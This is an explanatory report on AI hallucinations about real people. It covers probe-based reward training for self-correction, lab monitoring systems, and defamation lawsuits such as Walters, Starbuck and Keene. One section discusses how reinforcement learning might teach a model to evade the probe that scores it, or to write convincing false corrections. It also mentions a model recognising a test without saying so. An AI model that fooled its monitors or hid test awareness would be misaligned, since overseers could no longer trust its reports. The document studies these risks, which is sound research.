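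### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that trains Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes, using probe scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model tries several responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled many of Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them. The researchers used these labels to train four probes. One finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false. The other two grade Gemma's response to a doubtful claim, one scoring corrections and the other retractions.

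When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. In an answer about Babe Ruth, for example, the model credited him with twelve World Series titles, then interrupted itself and gave the correct number, seven. In an answer about Grace Kelly, it retracted the name it had just given for her mother, expressing doubt about it without offering a replacement.

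The reward for a correction or retraction is a product of three scores:

$$R=\text{legibility}\times\text{relevance}\times\text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma model supplies the first two scores by judging the text, and the probe for that type of response supplies the third. The reward is the product of the three, so hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would give a reward of about 0.65. A correction that is clear but probably false therefore earns little, as does one that changes the subject. The researchers adjusted the rewards to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions, since the model could otherwise have relied on retractions, which are easier.

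Rewards from probes cost about $3,800 in computing for the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini check every response with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but it applies to the whole system rather than to the trained model alone. The monitor has to run while the model writes, each correction has to go into the answer before the model continues, and the system has to generate 32 candidate responses to every flagged claim and choose the best. The reduction has three parts, each as a share of the original model's hallucinations:

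| Source of the reduction | Size |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors on its own | 10% |
| Earlier corrections in the text prevent later errors | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged errors | 13% |

Without corrections in the text, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model did about as well when it ran with the monitor and inserted its own corrections. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that the untrained model got a 24.9% reduction just from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. Much of the benefit therefore came from interrupting the model at suspicious claims rather than from training.

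The monitor missed 44% of the hallucinations that remained. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to deal with 42%. Overall, the system resolved only about a third of the remaining hallucinations. About 15% of the claims the monitor flagged weren't hallucinations.

Training didn't make the model noticeably vaguer. Its answers still contained about 63 checkable claims on average, and most benchmark scores hardly changed. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59, so a small part of the reduction in hallucinations may come from saying less. The same Gemini system that produced the training labels also counted the claims and hallucinations. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could affect both the rewards and the final score.

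In the published examples, the correction comes after the false claim, which stays in the text. If a model writes that a named person was convicted of fraud and then retracts it, the reader has still seen the accusation. A safer system would hold back each sentence until the monitor had checked it, and delete any false claim. This would add a short delay.

### Could training teach the model to fool the probe?

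If training rewards a model for a low-risk score from a probe, the model might learn to produce that score without becoming more accurate. The probe would then stop working as a monitor. Earlier research found that models can sometimes hide information from such probes by changing their internal activity.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the trained model writes, and the probes score the copy's activity. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activity alone. The scores for legibility and relevance limited how strange that text could become.

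They conclude that, in their setup, learning to make good corrections was easier for the model than learning to evade the probe. Two results support this. First, successful corrections and retractions became more common during training, as judged by Gemini, which used web search and had no access to the model's activations. Second, the reward probes chose good corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. If training had scrambled the relevant activations, the probes should have done worse on the trained model.

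This is reasonable evidence against the most worrying kind of evasion, but it has gaps. The comparison of the two sets of activations used only one training run. The reward came from the probes that grade corrections, not from the ones that detect false claims, so the experiment didn't test training directly against the detector. A frozen copy also can't prevent the model from learning to write false corrections that sound convincing. In one published example, a failed correction scored 0.785 out of 1.

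Longer training would give a model more chances to find and exploit such mistakes. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change the result. Goodfire calls the finding "only a first data point". A developer could get an early warning by keeping a separate probe out of training and regularly comparing its scores with web-checked answers.

### Different thresholds for crimes and birth years

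None of these systems takes account of how much harm a claim could do, so the same threshold applies to a birth year and a murder charge. A simple calculation shows how severity could change the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, $H$ the harm from publishing it if it is false, and $L$ the loss from withholding it if it is true. Withholding does less expected damage when

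$$pH>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{H+L}$$

If stating a false claim does as much harm as withholding a true one, as might be the case for a birth year, the system should withhold a claim that is more likely false than true. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as withholding a true one, the system should withhold any accusation with more than a 1% chance of being false.

Such a low threshold would be hard to apply because the system would need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. The published results don't show that probes are that precise, least of all for rare accusations. The system would also withhold many true claims. A voter may have good reason to ask about a politician's conviction, so $L$ is sometimes large as well.

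A strict threshold would still miss some of the worst errors. Cheang and colleagues had little success training a model to abstain on false associations, and an accusation against a crime reporter could likewise get a low risk score. The system would also need a separate classifier to recognise accusations, because a hallucination probe scores only how likely an error is.

A cruder rule may work better, in which the system requires a source for any claim that a named person committed a crime or serious misconduct, whatever the internal signal shows. The system would then use the probe to decide how to handle ordinary details, where a missed error does less damage.

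### The burden on obscure people

Abstaining on unfamiliar names protects private citizens from invented biographies, but it can also hide true information about them. A local tradesperson, a junior researcher or a candidate for a town council may want people to find accurate details about them. If the model answers questions about their famous competitors but not about them, users could wrongly infer that they are unimportant or don't exist. The wording of the abstention can reduce this risk by making clear that the model lacks information, without suggesting that none exists.

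Training data can make the imbalance worse. Obeso and colleagues told their labelling model to be especially sceptical of obscure, highly specific claims, and they counted details it couldn't verify as hallucinated. This is a sensible way to catch inventions, but a probe trained on such labels may learn to treat a lack of online evidence as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also suggest that smaller models wrongly flag some true statements by larger ones because they lack the knowledge to confirm them.

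When a model answers from memory, however, abstaining may lose very little true information. For example, withholding all of Bielik-11B's answers about the least popular entities in Brzezinka's study would lose only about six right answers in every hundred. The loss is probably greater for moderately known people, because a model may have stored several true facts about them even when its familiarity score for them is low. Many private citizens would also prefer that a chatbot say nothing about them, even if what it said were true.

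### Searching instead of abstaining

A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a search instead of an abstention. In the example with 265 flags, abstaining would deny an answer to 180 users who asked about people the model knows. With a search, those users would wait a little longer but still get an answer, and the system would run 265 searches instead of 1,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest a related design for training, in which a more resource-intensive checker takes over when a probe's result is inconclusive.

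Checking every claim takes much more work than checking every name. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a language model. They therefore use search to train a probe rather than to check each answer as the model writes it. A practical system might search once for an unfamiliar name and then use a token-level probe to choose which details to check further.

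Web search is also an imperfect check. The labelling system missed about one in five of the errors that researchers had planted, even though the passages came from Wikipedia and were relatively easy to verify. A search result may concern someone else with the same name, so it needs to match details such as the person's job or town before the model uses it. If nothing matches, the system should abstain, because the model may otherwise fall back on the guess that the search was meant to replace.

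Searching only after a flag also misses false claims about people the model recognises. A familiarity probe would rarely flag a famous journalist, so a false accusation against that journalist would rarely trigger a search. This is another reason to require a source for every accusation.

### What laboratories run in production

Leading laboratories use internal signals to check their models, but the systems they have described target problems other than invented biographies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by layers that include a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders. The monitoring is meant to catch AI agents that behave in unauthorised ways.

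In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

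*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activations into text. One model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both models for a close reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

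In principle, the same tool might show whether a model is recalling a fact about someone or making one up. No laboratory appears to have published such a test or announced an internal monitor for false claims about people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's post, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

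## Lawsuits and complaints over fabricated claims about people

Published tests rarely count false accusations against named people, so most of the public evidence comes from people who found one and complained. Their court filings often include screenshots or chat logs showing how commercial systems behaved with real users. But the filings usually give only one side's account, and few of the disputes have reached a ruling on the facts.

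In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. For a private person, fault usually means negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Companies often ask the judge to dismiss a suit at the start. When deciding, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a refusal to dismiss doesn't establish what a system wrote or who read it.

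### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights and is a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023, the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who was a friend of Walters and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the suit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the chat log step by step. It is one party's account, but the judge later relied on the same main events.

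1. Riehl pasted passages from the lawsuit into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.
2. He started a new chat and pasted only a link to the lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents.
3. He pasted the link again without any other text. ChatGPT apologised and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation.
4. He asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes, and this time it named Walters as the defendant.
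5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT invented one that described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.
6. He asked about news reports of the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about any.

Walters had never held either post, and the case number in ChatGPT's reply belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. The foundation's head told Riehl that the story was made up, and Riehl never published it. The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts, but neither got the same error.

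ChatGPT was right to decline when Riehl first gave it the link, because the version he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no connection to the internet. When he pasted the same link again, ChatGPT answered. A familiarity probe on Riehl's question would not have helped Walters, because the question contained only a web address. Walters's name first appeared in ChatGPT's answer, so only a monitor that checked the answer could have caught the claim.

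Walters sued in June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first over defamatory chatbot output. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial.

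Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. She cited ChatGPT's statements that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists her other reasons. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, and he had the real lawsuit to compare with the summary. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason added that because Riehl did not believe the output, it had no defamatory meaning in law.

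She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes this part of the order at length. On negligence, Walters had offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, or that OpenAI had failed to take them. He argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was itself negligent, but Cason held that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. On actual malice, which Walters had to prove as a public figure, she relied on unchallenged evidence from OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations as industry-leading.

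The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages. The law can sometimes presume harm, but presuming it here would also have required proof of actual malice because the accusation concerned a public issue.

The finding about the reader depends heavily on Riehl's unusual knowledge. The warnings in the chat are also weaker than they seem, because ChatGPT later contradicted them by answering that it could read the link. A user who knew nothing about the lawsuit might have taken that answer as a correction. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that even Riehl testified that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT was describing another, nonpublic lawsuit against Walters. The post on Goldman's blog concludes that the case was too weak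 to reveal much about when developers might be liable. The reader was informed, the claim wasn't published beyond him, and it caused no damage.

### Two lawsuits by Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and to Holocaust denial, and that Meta had not corrected the claims after he repeatedly reported them. Starbuck and Meta settled that August without disclosing the terms, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. No court made findings about what the chatbot had produced or why.

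In October 2025, Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. His *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Google's AI products produced a false biography portraying him as a sex offender and a violent criminal. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on the law blog *The Volokh Conspiracy*, says the Google case seems to involve a different model from the Meta case and mostly different hallucinations.

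The suit concerns 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to Starbuck, they included accusations of rape and of abusing an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and claims that he was convicted of assault in 2001 and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four repeated the claim about the Capitol riot. He also alleges that the systems invented sources for their accusations. Google does not argue that any of the 22 claims is true.

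Starbuck first complained in December 2023 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 outputs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that a Google spokesman told reporters the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023. The spokesman's statement doesn't answer Starbuck's allegations about output from 2025.

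It is less clear who else saw the claims. Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues did, and that two people he doesn't name approached him about things they had read, one to ask about assault allegations and the other believing he had taken part in the riot. He also alleges that Google's AI gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other users' conversations, so it may have hallucinated that number too.

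Google asked for dismissal, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements, shown actual malice or adequately described any damage. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware's rules, a claim can go ahead if success is possible, even if it is unlikely. She therefore accepted that some of the alleged 2.8 million users could have seen the outputs, and that Starbuck's letters could have given the responsible people at Google notice of them. She also let him rely, for now, on the chatbot's own statements about its design, and found that his stated fears for his family's safety were enough to allege damage.

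Google relied heavily on the Georgia ruling in favour of OpenAI. Adams distinguished it mainly because Cason had decided that case after seeing evidence of the warnings and of how the reader reacted. In Starbuck's case, no evidence yet showed which disclaimers users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. The case can now move on to the exchange of evidence, a stage Walters also reached before losing. There, Starbuck will have to identify actual readers.

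### Keene v. Google

While in prison for drug offences, James Keene helped the FBI by befriending a fellow inmate, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall. Apple TV dramatised the story in *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, displayed claims that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. One version cited a Wikipedia article that, he says, contained no such statement.

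Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a site that tracks AI disputes, describes Keene's claims that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. Google argued in court that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact, according to both this report and Mealey's *Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny also reports that Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed in September 2026. He treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, and found that the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

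In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that an overview in June 2026 still described him as serving a life sentence, now in Butner, North Carolina, and that overviews in September called him a former drug kingpin and mentioned a weapons conspiracy. He denies ever selling guns or facing a weapons charge, and he names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Bot Mutiny found no response from Google to the new complaint by mid-October, and there seems to have been no ruling on it since.

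Hall has been serving a life sentence at the federal prison in Butner. If the June output was as Keene describes it, the system seems to have attributed the killer's sentence to Keene, who informed on him. The two names appear together in nearly everything written about the case.

### Shared names

The error in *Battle v. Microsoft* is unusually easy to trace because it involves two men with nearly identical names. Jeffery Battle is an educator known as "The Aerospace Professor", and Jeffrey Battle is a convicted terrorist. A summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine began with the educator's career, then used the word "however" to introduce the other man's 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The educator sued in July 2023. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it may never produce a published ruling.

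A Canadian case looks similar. The musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone who shares his surname, and that it stated he had convictions for sexual offences and was on Canada's sex-offender registry. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he found out after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. He filed a $1.5 million claim in Ontario in February 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

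### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric is a company, but its case gives the clearest public record of how a search summary can misrepresent its sources. In September 2024, employees of the Minnesota solar installer noticed an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the firm for deceptive sales practices. No such suit existed. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through the four sources that Google cited:

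- A *Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar deals did not state that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, though TechHelp reports that it mentioned the company.
- A customer review of Wolf River did not mention an attorney general's lawsuit.
- The attorney general's own announcement named ten parties to a real lawsuit over solar sales, and Wolf River was not among them.
- A local news report on that lawsuit did not mention Wolf River either.

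The overview therefore based its false claim almost entirely on real information. It combined pages about a lawsuit against solar companies with pages about a solar company. Google's autocomplete may have made this more likely by suggesting searches that presuppose a lawsuit, such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

PPC Land reported that former customers told Wolf River they had backed out after seeing the claim in Google searches. One cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but its complaint describes specific lost contracts totaling hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), in *The Volokh Conspiracy*, nevertheless calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence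 of financial loss.

The main ruling so far is about which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan held in January 2026 that Google had missed the 30-day deadline. He sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, which don't appear to have ruled on the substance yet.

The plaintiffs in two later lawsuits allege subtler mistakes, in which AI summaries of real documents exaggerated the accusations in them, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (*The Volokh Conspiracy*, 2026). Newspapers often face libel claims of this kind. By the blog's count in June 2026, the two suits were the eighth and ninth in the US over allegedly defamatory AI output.

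### A German ruling against Google

In 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishing companies to dubious business practices. Users who searched for one of the companies together with the word "scam", which autocomplete had suggested, received a reply that confirmed the suspicion and then described subscription traps and poor customer service.

UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, explains that the overview had drawn on a warning about a different company, which really was under suspicion. Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content and so was entitled to the legal protection search engines have. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, Google had not corrected the claims even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court ordered Google to remove the claims or pay a fine.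 MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google has challenged the decision, so the matter is not settled even in Germany.

Unlike the American courts that refused to dismiss a case, this court found that the statements were false and that Google was responsible for them. But the publishers mainly needed the claims removed, and they didn't have to meet the American standard of actual malice.

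### People accused of crimes they had exposed or reported

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of a shire in Victoria, Australia, that ChatGPT said he had been found guilty of bribery and sentenced to prison. Hood had never been charged. He had worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank and had alerted the authorities to bribes that people connected with the company were paying to foreign officials. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice, and he seemed likely to bring the first defamation suit over ChatGPT, but he dropped the plan without filing, so no court has ruled on the claim.

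Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on criminal trials. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse. Prosecutors declined to take up his criminal complaint on the grounds that no human had written the statements. His case resembles the example of a crime reporter whom a model mistakes for a murderer, except that Copilot could search the web, so it may have either misread his articles or relied on an association from training.

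### The complaint about data accuracy

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The reply got some details right, including the number and sex of his children and his home town.

In March 2025, Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority through noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, instead of suing for defamation. The complaint relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway. The regulation requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine.

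A complaint based on accuracy avoids several obstacles in defamation law. Holmen did not need to show that OpenAI was at fault, that the claim had damaged his reputation or that anyone else had seen it. The last point matters because he had asked the question himself, and perhaps nobody else ever did. noyb also argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse inaccurate personal data.

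It is harder to say what OpenAI should correct. In an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said it could block information but not correct it. If the model made up the murders because it had nothing stored about Holmen, there may be no false record to erase. OpenAI could block the answer or train the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names, but neither is a correction in the ordinary sense. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT stopped producing the story after it began searching the web for information about people, but feared that the false data might remain in the model. Neither the Norwegian authority nor its Irish counterpart, which usually leads EU cases involving OpenAI, appears to have published a decision on Holmen's complaint.

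### What kind of error was each one?

The cases fall roughly into four kinds of error. A system may invent facts about someone it has little information about, falsely link a known person to something, merge people or companies with similar names, or misread a page it has retrieved. The table lists the most likely explanation for each case.

| Subject and system | Alleged false claim | Likeliest error | Latest known position |
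|---|---|---|---|
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, ChatGPT | Murdered two sons | Invention about a little-known person | No published decision |
| Mark Walters, ChatGPT | Embezzled money | Invention about an unread document, possibly helped by a known association | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Brian Hood, ChatGPT | Went to prison for bribery | False association | Dropped before filing |
| Robby Starbuck, Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot | False association | Settled in August 2025 |
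| Robby Starbuck, Google | Sexual assault, convictions, the riot | Probably a mixture of invention and false association | Dismissal denied in July 2026 |
| Martin Bernklau, Copilot | Committed crimes he had reported on | False association or misread pages | Prosecutors declined his complaint |
| James Keene, Google | Serving life for murder | False association or misread pages | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
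| Jeffery Battle, Bing | Convicted of seditious conspiracy | Merged namesakes | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Ashley MacIsaac, Google | Convicted of sexual offences | Merged namesakes | Untested in court |
| Wolf River Electric, Google | Sued by the attorney general | Misread pages | Back in Minnesota state court |
| Two German publishers, Google | Dubious business practices | Misread pages about another company | Google lost but has challenged the ruling |

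All of this sorting is inference from what each system wrote, what was true and what the system could read. No outsider has seen the activations behind any of these answers.

Some of the outputs have more than one possible explanation. The one about Holmen looks like pure invention, except that it included correct details about his family. The model could have had some information about him, or it could have guessed correctly, since a Norwegian's home town is fairly easy to guess if it is a large one. Walters had a real connection to the foundation, which may explain why the model produced his name. But false associations tend to produce the same answer repeatedly, and the accusation against him did not reappear the next day. That makes a guess more likely, although one failed attempt by each man is a very small test.

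In Starbuck's case, the repetition suggests the opposite. The four outputs about the Capitol riot appeared over 12 days, and Meta's chatbot had made a similar claim, so models may associate conservative activists with that event. A Google system could also have picked up the accusation from articles reporting that it was false, since by August 2025 news coverage of his suit against Meta had mentioned him alongside the riot many times.

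Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* reports on another suit, in which a Utah man named Murray alleges that an AI Overview generated accusations of sex crimes that appear nowhere else. The system may have fabricated claims about an obscure person, or it may have retrieved pages about someone else called Murray and confused the two. A good first test would be to compare the output with the pages it cited. Another would be to run the same question with search turned off, if Google allowed it.

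### What a signal about memory could have caught

A familiarity signal was most likely to have helped in Holmen's case. His name was probably unfamiliar to the model, and the answer seems to have come from memory, so a system that declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people could have prevented the false answer. It probably would not have helped Hood much, because the model evidently connected him with the bribery scandal but got his role wrong.

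It is also unlikely to have helped much in the AI Overviews or Bing cases. These systems write their summaries from web pages, and a model can misread a page about someone it never encountered in training. Wolf River may well have been unfamiliar to Google's model, but detecting that would have been a reason to search, which the system had already done. A useful monitor would need to check that each cited page supports the accusation and is about the same person or company. Even a simple check for Wolf River's name in the attorney general's announcement would have raised a warning.

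So many of the recent disputes involve search that evidence about how models recall facts from memory may apply to only a minority of them. The complaints by Walters, Hood and Holmen are the clearest examples of models relying on memory alone, and all three concern output from 2024 or earlier.

### Why lawsuits are a skewed sample

Nine American lawsuits filed by June 2026 can't show how often models falsely accuse people, because nobody outside the companies knows how many questions people ask about named individuals or how many answers contain false accusations. The cases also differ systematically from the errors that never reach a court.

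The subject of a false claim has to learn of it before they can complain or sue. Chatbot conversations are private, and an employer or landlord who reads a false accusation may reject the applicant without explanation. Wolf River learned of the false claims about it because customers explained why they were cancelling, and MacIsaac found out because a concert was cancelled. Well-known people have more followers to alert them. They are also more likely to know a lawyer and to benefit from publicity, as Walters did. He told friends that the media attention was huge, according to messages in OpenAI's brief.

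The law also discourages some people from suing. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's advice to potential plaintiffs, warns that people may have little recourse even when the harm to their reputation is real. Quinn Emanuel expects most plaintiffs to be limited to damages they can prove. A private citizen who can't document a lost job or contract therefore has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. Smaller errors, such as a wrong employer or birth year, almost never lead to lawsuits, so accusations of serious crime are heavily overrepresented in court cases.

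The sample may also include outputs that ordinary users would rarely see. People who discover one false claim tend to keep asking, and repeated or leading questions can produce more. Google argues that such questioning led to some of its chatbot's statements about its own bias in Starbuck's case. Without the full prompts, outsiders can't tell whether a simple question about him would have produced the same accusations.

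Finally, disputes can end before anyone establishes what went wrong. Meta settled, Battle's case went to arbitration, and Hood never filed. Companies can also correct or block an output as soon as someone complains, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce it. Even the fullest public record, the chat log in *Walters*, contains only the text of the conversation.

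## What internal signals could show about legal fault

A chat log records what a system wrote, but in most US defamation cases the plaintiff must also prove that the company was at fault. If a model's internal activity indicates that a name is unfamiliar, and the model then makes up a criminal record for that person, the plaintiff could argue that the company had a warning and ignored it. The strength of this argument depends on which standard of fault applies and whose knowledge counts.

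### Negligence, actual malice and whose mind counts

Negligence depends on whether the company took the care a reasonable company would have taken. Actual malice, the test for public figures, depends on what the defendant knew or suspected, not on spite. The law professor Eugene Volokh applies both tests to AI in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A private person can win by proving negligence and actual harm if the statement concerns a public matter. For purely private matters, states could in theory impose liability without fault, but almost all require negligence.

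A public figure also needs stronger evidence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the Georgia court required Mark Walters to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood [it] was circulating false information". The Supreme Court left this actual malice standard in place in mid-2026, when it declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's challenge to it in his appeal against CNN, as Masnick reported on the news site Techdirt.

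Courts developed these tests for statements that people write or approve. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that AI has no state of mind and that searching for one is largely fruitless, which leaves the state of mind of people at the company. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) applied the rule that a plaintiff must show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those might be a reporter and an editor, but it is much less clear who they are at an AI company, and Adams found little case law on the question. She would not rule out Google's lawyers, since managing such a system is a team effort.

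Another approach is to treat the AI system as an employee, because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) records this suggestion from a participant, who treated the user, not the developer, as the employer. The report warns that this approach still raises hard questions about intent. In a public figure's libel suit, someone would still have to decide whether the "employee" knew the statement was false. A model's activations might then be direct evidence of fault, but only if a court accepted that a computer program can know something in the legal sense.

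### Could ignoring the signal be negligent?

Volokh compares a chatbot that defames people to a product with a defective design, where a plaintiff can point to a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the injury. He suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that a system could automatically recheck any allegation of misconduct before showing it. When he asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. He asked for more detail, and it apologised and replied that there were no such allegations. If one more question can make a system withdraw an accusation, the company could perhaps have the system run that check before showing the accusation to the user.

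Another alternative design could use a familiarity probe. If the model didn't recognise the name in a question, the system would either search for the person or decline to answer. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues listed abstaining when uncertain as a design option, though they called measuring uncertainty reliably an unsolved problem. Later experiments make this option look more practical, so a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would at least have tried it.

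*Operational Agency* (2026) makes a related proposal to use an AI system's own predictions of likely outcomes as evidence that harm was foreseeable, much as courts use manufacturers' internal risk assessments. The comparison to risk assessments fits a detector's test results better than it fits activations. An engineer who measures how often a model invents criminal convictions has assessed a risk, but a low familiarity score inside the model is not a prediction of harm, and possibly nobody has ever looked at it.

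The plaintiff would also have to show that the safer design would have made a difference. In a brief in Walters's case, a clinic at New York University urged the court to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the outputs about him, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. The clinic also warned that basing liability only on a company's general awareness of hallucinations would raise serious free-speech concerns.

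Checking whether the model recognized the name in the question might have prevented the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but it would have missed Walters, whose name appeared only in the answer.

The company could also point to false alarms. In Obeso and colleagues' trial, a hallucination probe blocked more than half of Llama 3.3 70B's right answers along with most of its wrong ones. A familiarity probe also measures whether the model recognizes an entity, not whether a claim about it is false. The company could add that most of the evidence comes from small open models. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the company can run the same experiments on its own models while outsiders can't, and a judge could reasonably want to know whether it did.

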